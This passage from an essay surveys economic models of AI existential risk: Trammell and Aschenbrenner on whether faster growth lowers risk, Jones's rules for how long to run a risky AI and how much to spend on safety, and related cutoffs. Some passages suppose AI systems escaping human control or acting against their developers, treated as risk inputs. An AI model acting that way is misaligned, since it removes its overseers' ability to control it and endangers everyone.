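In the simulation, society gives up nothing for safety until risk peaks, which is clearly unrealistic because people already make such sacrifices. Toby Ord estimated that spending aimed specifically at existential risk was about $100 million a year in 2020, a figure the paper considers far too low as a measure of all relevant sacrifices. According to the paper, a small change to the hazard formula would let safety spending and risk rise together for a while without affecting the long run.

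They then calculate the effect of a sudden ten-year leap in technology. Technology jumps by 22% today and continues to grow at 2% a year from its new level, so the world skips the next ten years of the hazard curve. This lowers cumulative risk by 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. A gradual acceleration can bring an additional benefit once mitigation has begun, because a planner who expects a richer future has more to protect and tightens safety policy before the extra wealth arrives.

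The leap raises the chance of survival only slightly. If whatever produced it also carried a one-time existential risk of more than about 1.1%, the total chance of survival would fall.

Very slow growth, in contrast, makes catastrophe certain even under the planner's policy. If technology grows only as a power of time, that power must exceed 5 with these parameters for survival to be possible. (The paper's general formula for this condition mistakenly swaps α and β.) If technology grew as the fourth power of time, it would still advance without limit, but society would become safer too slowly to survive.

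### Bostrom's urn

All the risk discussed so far has been state risk, which people can reduce by leaving the dangerous state sooner. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a different kind of danger, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning broadly beneficial, but one day humanity may draw a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilisation that invented it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. In his Works in Progress essay, Aschenbrenner illustrated the idea with the first nuclear test. Some physicists had worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead.

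The risk that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere was purely a transition risk, because the danger ended with the test. The nuclear arsenals that followed are a state risk, as are many of the inventions Bostrom had in mind, such as a cheap weapon of mass destruction that anyone could build.

To cover transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of development as well:

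δ = δ̄ × A^α × s^ζ × x^β.

The exponent ζ measures how strongly the yearly hazard responds to the speed of progress. At double the speed, the yearly hazard is 2^ζ times as high, but the world spends only half as long at each level of technology. The risk of passing through each level therefore changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is below 1, acceleration lowers total risk. If ζ is exactly 1, as in Jones's 2016 and 2024 models, each invention carries the same danger whenever it arrives, and speed doesn't affect total risk. If ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous when they happen at the same time than one after another, and acceleration raises total risk.

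Policy changes the value of ζ below which a brief acceleration lowers total risk. Faster development makes each year more dangerous, so the planner restricts consumption more. Once mitigation is under way, the threshold is 1 + β/(γ−1), which equals 5 when β is 2 and γ is 1.5. The table shows how, with these values, doubling the speed changes the risk of passing through a level.

| ζ | Change in risk without policy | Change in risk with mitigation under way |
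|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk only) | × 0.50 | × 0.50 |
| 0.5 | × 0.71 | × 0.54 |
| 1 | × 1.00 | × 0.57 |
| 1.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.62 |
| 2 | × 2.00 | × 0.66 |

A higher γ lowers the threshold because the marginal value of consumption then rises faster as consumption falls, so the planner cuts consumption only slightly in a more dangerous year. At γ = 3 the threshold is 2.

The authors warn against relying on this result because their formula assumes that one sacrifice protects against every experiment under way. If two experiments happen one after the other, halving the risk of each means halving consumption twice, but if they happen together, society has to halve it only once. Testing wastewater for new diseases does help against every dangerous biological experiment at once, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. AI safety probably includes both kinds of protection. A better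 method for detecting deception could apply to many systems, while careful testing before release has to be repeated for each new model.

The higher threshold also applies only after society has begun to give up consumption for safety, which happens around 2049 in the paper's simulation. For an acceleration today, the threshold would still be 1.

### The safest speed

When all risk is transitional, stopping progress completely is safest, because there is no danger without new inventions. Slowing down is much less effective, because a slower society still makes every invention eventually. With ζ at 1 and no policy, progress at a tenth of the present speed carries the same total risk as progress at the present speed.

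Stopping technological progress does not minimize total risk if there is any state risk, meaning the ongoing danger of staying at the current level of technology. Stopping prevents catastrophic new discoveries but leaves existing dangers in place.

In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner combine the two kinds of risk and ask which growth rate of technology minimises the total. They conclude that this rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below it, faster progress raises both consumption and the chance of survival. A passage from the new version, reprinted in 2PM's business newsletter article *Strategy* (2026), explains when the best rate is finite. If running experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them in sequence, faster growth lowers state risk but raises transition risk, and at some speed the two effects balance. The best rate is still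 positive, however, "as long as there is any state risk at all".

A simplified calculation shows how the safest speed depends on today's hazards. Suppose that there is no policy response, that ζ is 2, and that today's state hazard and transition hazard are both 0.1% a year. For each step in technology, progress at s times today's speed then brings a state risk proportional to 0.1/s and a transition risk proportional to 0.1 × s. Their sum is smallest at s = 1, which is today's speed. If the transition hazard is instead 0.4%, the safest speed is half of today's. If it is 10%, the safest speed is a tenth of today's, and if it is 0.025%, the safest speed is twice today's. The safest speed is positive in every case, so showing that it is positive does not establish whether the world should speed up from where it is now.

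The current level of risk matters too. In the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a commenter objected that risk may be low now and very high at its peak, in which case stagnation might be better than "climbing the risk mountain". Whether it is better depends on the goal. Suppose continued progress carries a cumulative hazard of 3, which leaves a 5% chance of getting past the peak and then surviving forever. Someone who cares only about surviving forever will choose progress, because stagnating at a constant hazard offers no chance of that. Someone who values the next few thousand years may reasonably prefer to stagnate at a hazard of 0.01% a year, under which the world would last 10,000 years on average.

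Halting technology would not stop other things from changing. The forum post *Safe stasis fallacy* gives the example of the movement against nuclear power. Because the pressure for economic growth continued, delaying nuclear plants led to more coal burning rather than lower power use.

### When safety keeps its own timetable

Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give the strongest counterexample to the argument for speed. They suppose that the hazard is A × x, where technology, A, grows as (1+t)^k. Here x now stands for policies and protective tools that improve with time regardless of technology, and it equals 1/(1+t)².

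If technology does not advance, k is 0, the hazards add up to 1 and the chance of surviving forever is 37%. If k is 0.5, they add up to 2 and the chance is 13.5%. If k is 1 or more, the sum is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Accelerating from k = 0.5 to k = 1.5 therefore cuts the chance of survival from 13.5% to zero. Stagnation is safer than growth here, as it was in the 2019 model when safety research continued without growth in consumption.

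Some real protections may follow a timetable of this kind. Treaties need years of negotiation, and courts and legislatures are unlikely to work twice as fast just because laboratories do. Alignment research is harder to classify because better AI systems can speed it up, but some of it may require time to observe how existing systems behave.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion assumes that policy responds optimally to technology. They accept that poor policy could weaken or even reverse the benefit of acceleration, and they note that Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley consider the actual response to existential risk far from optimal, even under conventional discounting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner still put the burden of proof on those who want to slow down, arguing that slowing technology lowers total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh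 the benefits of faster progress.

*The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh published by the Australian Treasury, argues that companies build dangerous AI capability faster than defences against it. A company earns money from a more powerful AI system, while much of the benefit of better safeguards goes to rivals, other countries and future generations. Leigh interprets the 2026 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper as showing that faster growth can raise or lower existential risk, depending on how it affects protection.

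*AI acceleration: the solution to AI risk*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, presents the work as support for the view that progress creates wealthy, capable societies that can deal with unforeseen problems. However, the 2024 paper states that it is not arguing against regulation of risky technologies, since much of the benefit of growth in its model comes from bringing severe regulation sooner. The paper also says that it provides no reasons to oppose all large sacrifices for safety, and names the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto as an example of writing that might be read as taking that position.

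### If most AI risk is transitional

In slides for an economics conference in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk. If this describes most of the danger from AI, the argument for speed is much weaker, because reaching a one-time risk sooner does not reduce it. Acceleration would help mainly by shortening exposure to other dangers, such as nuclear war, and by making people richer before the risky step.

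Whether waiting lowers total risk depends on how quickly AI becomes safer in the meantime. The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* compares the one-time risk from deploying a superintelligent system, which falls over time, with a background risk from everything else. If the background risk never falls below some minimum above zero, humanity should eventually deploy the system, however dangerous it is, because waiting forever means certain extinction. The best date may still be many years away. Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year and the one-time risk is 10% today, falling by about 5% of its value each year. The first year of waiting then removes about 0.5 percentage points of AI risk and adds 0.1 points of other risk. Waiting remains worthwhile for about 32 years, until the AI risk has fallen to 2%. If nobody uses the delay to make AI safer, even the first year of waiting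 raises total risk.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies the distinction to AI laboratories. The longer a deployed system is in use, the more opportunities it has to act against its developers' intentions, which is a state risk. Training a stronger system with unknown properties carries a risk that depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Slowing development therefore adds months of state risk and leaves the risk of the advance itself unchanged, unless safety researchers use the extra time to reduce it.

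In Gan's scenario, AI advances in 18 months from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75% chance that humans lose control irreversibly. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A laboratory can reduce the chance to 8% by putting all its computing power into safety research before following the same development path, even if that research is barely productive enough for the plan to meet its limits on monthly risk and delay. The plan reduces the value of AI services over five years by 13%. Delay helps here because safety knowledge grows while capability development is paused, much as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample.

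Speeding up AI alone also differs from the balanced acceleration in the paper's main results. The paper recommends measures against risk when they are well targeted and do little to slow general progress. A limit on the most dangerous AI systems could meet this test if growth elsewhere continued, but it would slow progress much more if most future progress depended on those systems.

The justified level of risk also depends on the potential reward. If humanity has a 65% chance of surviving forever, as in the simulation, an AI that permanently removed every other danger would justify a one-time risk of up to 35% for someone who cared only about that survival. An AI that brought progress forward by ten years would justify only about 1.1%.

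These limits assume that the danger from AI ends once the first powerful system has arrived safely. A software engineer working in AI questioned this in the discussion under Harris's summary, arguing that the risk of systems escaping control would recur in every century in which they remained more intelligent than people. In that case advanced AI would bring a state risk, and long-term survival would require the yearly chance of losing control to keep falling towards zero.

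## The view that advanced AI is a gamble to be priced

If advanced AI may pose a danger every year that people use it, a society has to decide how many years of use the benefits justify. Charles Jones weighs the danger against the benefits, taking as given both the growth that a technology brings and its risk. He first did this for inventions in general in *Life and Growth* (2016), where he studied a world in which some technologies save lives and others, such as nuclear power or engineered viruses, can end them.

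### Russian roulette with inventions

Jones set out his simplest model in a 2013 draft of *Life and Growth*. Each person lives for one period and chooses whether to do research. With probability 1 − π the research succeeds and raises consumption by a fraction ḡ. With probability π it ends in a disaster that kills the person. Someone who does no research keeps the same consumption and runs no risk. To a close approximation, research is worthwhile as long as

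ḡ > π/(1 − π) × v(c),

where v(c) is the value of a period of life, measured in periods of consumption. The next generation inherits the higher consumption and faces the same choice.

Since ḡ and π never change, the outcome depends on what happens to v(c) as people get richer. If γ is below 1, v(c) approaches a constant, so a rich society that finds the gamble worthwhile will keep taking it. If γ is 1 or more, v(c) rises without limit, and at some level of consumption research stops for good.

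If research adds 2% to consumption and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, it is worthwhile until v(c) reaches about 20. If v(c) is 6 at today's American consumption, as in Jones's later work, a society with γ = 2 stops the research when it is three times as rich as the United States today. A society with γ = 1 (log utility) also stops, but only when it is about a million times as rich.

In the fuller version of the model, researchers can also work on ideas that save lives, and consumption growth slows but never stops. In one of Jones's examples it falls from 4% to 1%. Aschenbrenner took his two sectors from this version. The newsletter New Things Under the Sun offers some evidence that rich societies shift towards safety. Drugs and medical devices made up about 2% of American patents for a long time and now make up more than 10%. A γ above 1 would produce this pattern, but so would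 an ageing population or better biology.

### How long to run the AI

Jones applied the same reasoning to AI in his 2023 working paper, and a revised version appeared in a journal as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*. A society can run an advanced AI for T years. While it runs, consumption per person grows at the rate g, and the world faces a hazard rate δ. Consumption therefore ends at c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Those who survive consume the same amount forever after, so expected welfare is proportional to

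e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

One more year of AI costs δ × u(c), the chance of losing everything multiplied by the welfare at stake. It brings g × u′(c) × c, the extra consumption converted into welfare. The society should continue until the two are equal, which happens when

v(c) = g/δ.

The AI should run until the value of a year of life equals the growth rate it brings divided by the yearly existential risk. Neither population size nor the discount rate affects when to stop.

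Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, a deliberately generous assumption. With a yearly risk of 1%, the ratio g/δ is 10, so the AI should run until v(c) has risen from 6 to 10. Under log utility v(c) equals 6 + log c, with today's American consumption set at 1, so log c has to reach 4. That is a 55-fold rise in consumption, compared with a rise of about 18-fold in American income per person since 1870. It takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

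With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. The AI runs for 4.5 years, with a total risk of about 4%. With γ = 3, it runs for 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, but the value of a year of life is already 6, so the society never switches the AI on, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. The dividing line is a yearly risk of about 1.7%, which is 10% divided by 6. The table applies Jones's rule to other levels of risk.

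| Yearly risk | Years of AI, γ = 1 | Total risk, γ = 1 | Years of AI, γ = 2 | Total risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 2.6% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 9.5% | 0.9 | 1.4% |
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Under log utility, a safer AI leads to a higher total existential risk because the society runs it for much longer. The total approaches 63% as the yearly risk approaches zero. With γ = 2, the total never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the yearly risk.

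The rule assumes that consumption never grows without AI, which overstates the benefit of AI. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, lets consumption grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off. With γ at 1.01, 10% annual growth while the AI is on and a yearly risk of 1%, this cuts the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

The change matters even more when γ is 2. AI adds only 8 percentage points of growth, so the ratio falls from 10 to 8. The future at stake is also worth more, because people will become richer even without AI. With a discount rate of 2%, the value of that future relative to the gain from extra consumption rises from 6 to 13. That exceeds 8, so the society never switches the AI on, even at a yearly risk of 1%. The same holds for any discount rate below 7%.

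### A single draw

Jones's other model has no yearly risk. A social planner either adopts the AI permanently or never does. Adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction. If humanity survives, consumption grows faster forever, and without AI it grows by 2% a year. The planner should adopt the AI if the one-time risk is below the cutoff

1 − (welfare without AI)/(welfare with AI).

Welfare is the discounted sum of the utility of everyone alive. In the 2023 working paper, Jones uses an effective discount rate of 2%, which is the planner's impatience minus population growth. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, and the sum for each person alive today is 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g), where g is the growth rate. That gives 325 with ordinary growth of 2% and about 342 with growth of 10%. The faster growth from AI raises welfare by about 5%, so the cutoff is 4.9%.

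| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 16.7% | 33.7% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The figures are Jones's, except the γ = 1.5 row, which applies his formula to the value Aschenbrenner used in his simulations.

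The column for infinite consumption describes an economic singularity, in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once. With γ = 2, this raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because utility has a ceiling. Today's utility is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so infinite wealth closes a gap equal to one-seventh of the ceiling. Ordinary growth would eventually close the same gap, and at these discount and growth rates it provides half the benefit of closing it immediately. The singularity's additional benefit is therefore half of one-seventh of the ceiling, which gives the 7.1% cutoff. With γ = 3, the gap is one-thirteenth of the ceiling and ordinary growth provides two-thirds of the benefit, so the cutoff is 2.6%.

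If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound, and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and notes that economists mostly work with γ above 1. The caution in his results therefore comes mostly from the upper bound on utility.

The ceiling may also rise. Houlden relays Philip Trammell's point that the best life money can buy improves as people invent new products. A thousand years ago, no amount of money could buy antibiotics. If an AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the cutoff for a singularity with γ = 2 would rise from 7.1% to about 19%.

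### Longer lives

An AI that can raise growth to 10% might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones therefore considers an AI that halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With γ = 2 and growth of 10%, the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29%. With halved mortality, the cutoffs for γ of 2 or 3 all lie between 26% and 31%.

Extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, but extra years of life do not. Jones writes that mortality and extinction are "in the same units". An AI that removed a 1% yearly risk of dying from disease but created a 1% yearly risk of human extinction would leave a person's chance of survival unchanged.

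However, the large cutoffs depend on the assumption that the birth rate stays the same when mortality halves. The 2023 formula counts only how many people are alive and how much they consume, so halving mortality matters only because it makes population grow half a percentage point faster each year forever. This lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5% and makes the future worth about a third more. If people had fewer children as they lived longer, so that population followed its old path, the cutoff for γ = 2 would fall back to 4.9%.

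Jones recognises that faster population growth drives this result and offers another example. Suppose the same number of people are born every year, each with the same yearly welfare. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population once, without raising its growth rate, and a planner who does not discount would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it. But this planner, too, values longer lives because they mean more people are alive at any time.

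The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, asks why AI would change death rates but not birth rates. If AI also raises population growth, the cutoff for acceptable risk rises, and fast enough growth would justify risks that harsimony calls suicidal. With population growth of 2% after AI instead of 1%, the cutoff in harsimony's version of the model is 52%. If the value of extra people diminishes as their number grows, the cutoff falls to 36% or 8%, depending on how quickly that value diminishes.

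### Counting the future more, or not at all

Without gains in lifespan, a planner who discounts the future less will accept less risk, because they place more value on the future that extinction would destroy. When Jones lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55%, the cutoff for a singularity falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ = 2 and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ = 3. The cutoff approaches zero as the discount rate does.

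When AI also halves mortality, lower discounting has the opposite effect, raising the cutoff with γ = 2 from 30% to 91%. Faster population growth lowers the effective discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05%. Dividing by this smaller rate makes the future with AI worth about 11 times as much as the future without it, so the planner accepts a very high risk to obtain it.

Jones changed this part of the model before publication. According to the revision notes in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, the April 2024 version uses two discount rates. Individuals apply a private rate to their own future years, and the planner applies a social rate to later generations, so lowering the social rate no longer changes how much people value their own old age.

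Houlden considers an AI that brings a singularity and doubles lifespan. If people discount their own future by 1% a year and face a 1% yearly chance of death, a lifetime is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of present welfare. Halving mortality raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years, a gain that a 25% chance of extinction exactly cancels. When the social discount rate is close to zero, most of the generations that count live near the utility ceiling with or without AI, so only the longer lifespan matters and the cutoff approaches 25%. The revision removes the 91% figure, but a planner who cares equally about all generations would still accept about a 25% chance of extinction.

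The acceptable risk of extinction is highest for people who give no weight to future generations. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive now. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will die anyway. He estimates that people have 40 years left on average. If medicine developed by a superintelligent AI kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching the AI would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

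Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk. He later adds discounting and a declining value of extra years, and points out that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. If people discount their own future by 3% a year, his middle rate, the same comparison gives a cutoff of 44%. If medicine adds only 20 years, the undiscounted cutoff is 33%.

### Is a 10% chance of extinction like losing 10% of people?

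Jones's calculations treat the certain death of 10% of the population as equally bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies. Each individual faces the same risk in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, and that taking their view seriously could lead to lower cutoffs.

The assumption goes back to his earlier work. A 2010 draft of *Life and Growth* gives both interpretations of its death rate and shows how their results differ. If γ is below 1 and the risk falls on each person separately, people live shorter lives but the economy grows forever. If it falls on everyone together, the economy grows until the disaster, which is certain to happen eventually.

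If population can recover, a 10% chance of extinction is a much larger expected loss of welfare than the death of 10% of people. For a rough calculation, suppose 10% of people die and the survivors' numbers grow by 1% a year until they reach the old total. Recovery takes about 11 years, and the lost welfare is about half a year's worth for the original population. With a discount rate of 2%, the whole future is worth 50 years of that population's welfare, so the loss is about 1% of it. A 10% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 10% of the future, or ten times as much. With a discount rate of 0.1%, it is about 200 times as much.

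In the models of Growiec and Prettner (2025), parents can partly or fully hedge against their own deaths by having children, but nothing hedges against human extinction. So for people who care about their descendants, a lower risk of dying from disease does not make up for an equal rise in the risk of extinction. This weakens the case for the cutoffs of 25–30%, which come almost entirely from trading one risk for the other.

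Actual government spending suggests the opposite. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that $3 billion of American spending on asteroid defence has roughly halved the risk of a devastating collision. She finds that this spending makes sense only if an American life is worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark that Jones uses. However, her risk estimate counts asteroids that would destroy one city as if they would kill the whole country. The same arithmetic with only collisions that could end civilisation gives about $1.2 million, which is still far below the benchmark.

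This may not reveal how much people care about extinction. Chevalier suggests that the public may struggle to judge very small probabilities, and that each country may leave the cost to others.

### Who would take the bet

Under Jones's rule, the AI stops once consumption reaches a certain level, and people start from very different levels. With γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, that level is 11/7 of average American consumption, or about $63,000 a year. Anyone who already consumes more than that would not want the AI to start at all. The table shows how long people at four levels of consumption would choose to run the AI if it raised everyone's consumption by 10% a year.

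| Yearly consumption | Run and total risk at 1% a year | Run and total risk at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 18 years, 17% | 12 years, 22% |
| $20,000 | 11 years, 11% | 5 years, 10% |
| $40,000 | 4.5 years, 4% | Never |
| $80,000 | Never | Never |

Only one of these runs can happen, and if it ended in extinction, the people who had voted against it would die too. The table also assumes that the poor share fully in the growth. If the gains went mainly to the owners of AI companies, the poor would bear the same risk for a smaller reward.

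People with the same income can also differ in their tolerance for risk. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. In his model, an entrepreneur with γ = 1 would run the AI for 40 years, while an average American with γ = 2 would stop after less than five.

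Bostrom also argues that old and sick people should prefer an earlier launch, because they have fewer years to lose and may not live to see a later one. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that actors who care mainly about their own survival should take larger gambles than humanity as a whole should. Averaging over everyone hides these conflicts. Whether a model recommends running AI for decades or not at all can depend on whose γ and income it uses.

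### Where the risk figures come from

Jones describes his illustrative yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up" and says he aims to show which forces matter, not to decide whether to shut down AI. But under log utility, doubling the risk from 1% to 2% cuts the recommended time to run AI from 40 years to zero. He wrote that the uncertainty about AI surely covers both values, so the rule is not a usable guide in that case. The cutoffs in his other model avoid this problem because they are levels of acceptable risk, calculated without assuming how much risk there is. Someone still has to estimate the actual risk to compare it with a cutoff.

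The models also assume that an AI which escapes human control would do harm. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that this ignores the incentives such an AI might have to help people or leave them alone. If a misaligned AI would sometimes let humanity live well, the chance of extinction is lower than the chance of losing control.

Some recent estimates are far above Jones's figures. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgements Gan uses, proposes as an example that regulators cap the existential risk from each leading AI company at 1% a month, or about 12% a year. With a value of life of 6, a single company at this limit would have to raise growth above 72% a year to justify the risk, so consumption would roughly double every year.

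The same group's 75% chance of losing control at full speed is higher than every cutoff in Jones's table for γ of 1.5 or more. If losing control means extinction, even the 8% chance that remains under Gan's safety-first plan is too high for a planner with γ = 2 who expects faster growth, or even infinite consumption, but no fall in mortality. A planner who also expects AI to halve mortality, and accepts Jones's way of counting the extra lives, would accept the 8% risk.

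## The view that the risk justifies heavy safety spending

In Jones's earlier models, society could refuse advanced AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) instead assumes that companies will develop it and asks what share of output people should give up to lower the chance that it kills everyone. His main calculation gives no weight to future generations, so the answer depends only on what people alive today would pay to stay alive.

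### From Covid-19 to a spending rule

Jones starts with the sacrifice the United States made during Covid-19. The disease killed about 1.3 million Americans, and he puts its mortality rate at roughly 0.3%. People cut back on work, travel and shopping, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many AI researchers think the chance of an AI catastrophe is higher than 0.3%, so a similar sacrifice might make sense. At the same ratio of lost GDP to mortality risk, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for a decade.

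Jones does not rely on the comparison with Covid, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% of GDP was the right amount to spend. A 2020 study he wrote with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that Americans would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44%. In the slides *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, adds that the deaths from Covid and the costs of avoiding them were well defined, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy.

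This method of valuing a lower risk of death applies more broadly than the specific figures. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, as Jones's earlier work does, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over two decades, it comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year.

This is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk. To find out how much they should actually spend, Jones needs to know how far the money lowers it. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of T years, ten in the baseline. At the end of the period, they face a one-time risk of extinction. The best division is the one at which the last dollar spent on safety brings exactly a dollar's worth of benefit. Its cost is the welfare from a dollar of consumption, and its benefit is the fall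 in risk multiplied by the welfare of the rest of a person's life. Rearranging this condition gives

safety spending / consumption = effectiveness × one-time risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption at $56,000 a year. Jones first uses numbers he considers low: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180. Their product is 1.8%. Nobody has measured effectiveness, and Jones offers 0.01 only as a plausible figure.

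### Diminishing returns and the results

For a fuller answer, Jones specifies how the risk falls as spending rises. His function is equivalent to

remaining risk = starting risk × (1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^n),

where n is total safety spending, measured in years of GDP. The removable share φ is the part of the risk that unlimited spending would eliminate. The parameter ξ is the fraction of that part that one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline the starting risk is 1% and both parameters are 0.5. One year's GDP then lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, a second lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount lowers it below 0.5%.

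With γ = 2, the best choice in the baseline is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. This share is far above 1.8% because effectiveness at that level of spending is 0.275, whereas the rough version assumed 0.01. The table gives some of Jones's other cases, each with one input changed.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
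|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Removable share φ of 0.2 | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Removable share φ of 0.8 | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| ξ of 0.2 | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| ξ of 0.8 | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people as numerous as today's also count | 29.5% | 0.56% |

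Safety spending is highest at intermediate values of ξ, the effectiveness of that spending. If spending barely reduces the risk, people keep their money, and if it reduces the risk a great deal, a smaller sum is enough.

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also drew them at random ten million times. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, φ from 0 to 1 and ξ from 0 to 0.99, with every value equally likely. The best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Raising the maximum risk to 10% increased the average to 20.7%. These draws treat a removable share of 90% as being as likely as one of 10%. Someone who doubts that money can remove much of the danger would put more weight on shares near zero and get more runs with no spending.

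Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. In Jones's equation, that first dollar is worth

−T × ln(1 − ξ) × φ × starting risk × value of remaining life.

At the baseline this is 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122, or about $4.20. The last factor is 122 rather than 180 because people will be ten years older when the risk arrives and Jones discounts the future by 1% a year. The result falls below a dollar if φ is less than 1/(6.93 × 0.01 × 122), or about 0.12. Jones's own rough version uses 5 instead of 6.93, which puts the limit near 0.17. With φ back at 0.5, spending also drops to zero if the starting risk is below 0.24%, or if spending a year's GDP would eliminate less than 15% of the removable risk.

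### A mismatch of units

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Giving up 15.8% of $56,000 a year for ten years costs each person about $88,000 and lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. Jones values a life at $7.5 million by the time the risk arrives, so that reduction is worth only about $25,000 to each person.

The equation in the March 2025 paper measures spending in blocks of T years' income but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. In the baseline, T is ten, so a life worth 180 years of consumption should count as 18 blocks, and the equation overstates the benefit of each dollar tenfold. With both in the same unit, the first dollar spent brings about 42 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend at a 1% risk is zero. Of the ten cases in the table, only the last still justifies any spending, about 5% of GDP a year. By a rough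 calculation, more than four-fifths of the random draws would justify no spending.

With matching units and the other baseline values, safety spending is still worthwhile when the starting risk exceeds about 2.4%. The best share of GDP to spend is 8.3% at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk, where the limit of 0.12 on φ applies. The median AI researcher in the survey Jones cites estimated the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jones's conclusion therefore holds for people who accept such estimates, but for a selfish public facing a 1% risk, safety measures would have to be cheaper or more effective than his baseline assumes to justify the spending. The back-of-envelope figure of 1.8% falls to about 0.18% of GDP a year, or some $50 billion.

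In slides from August 2025, Jones said it was straightforward to justify spending $100 billion a year on safety, a third of 1% of American GDP. At his value of life, that spending is worthwhile over a decade if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points. His baseline function gives a reduction of about 0.01 points. The case for $100 billion therefore depends on how much the spending lowers the risk, and his illustrative parameters are too pessimistic to support it when the risk is 1%.

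### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

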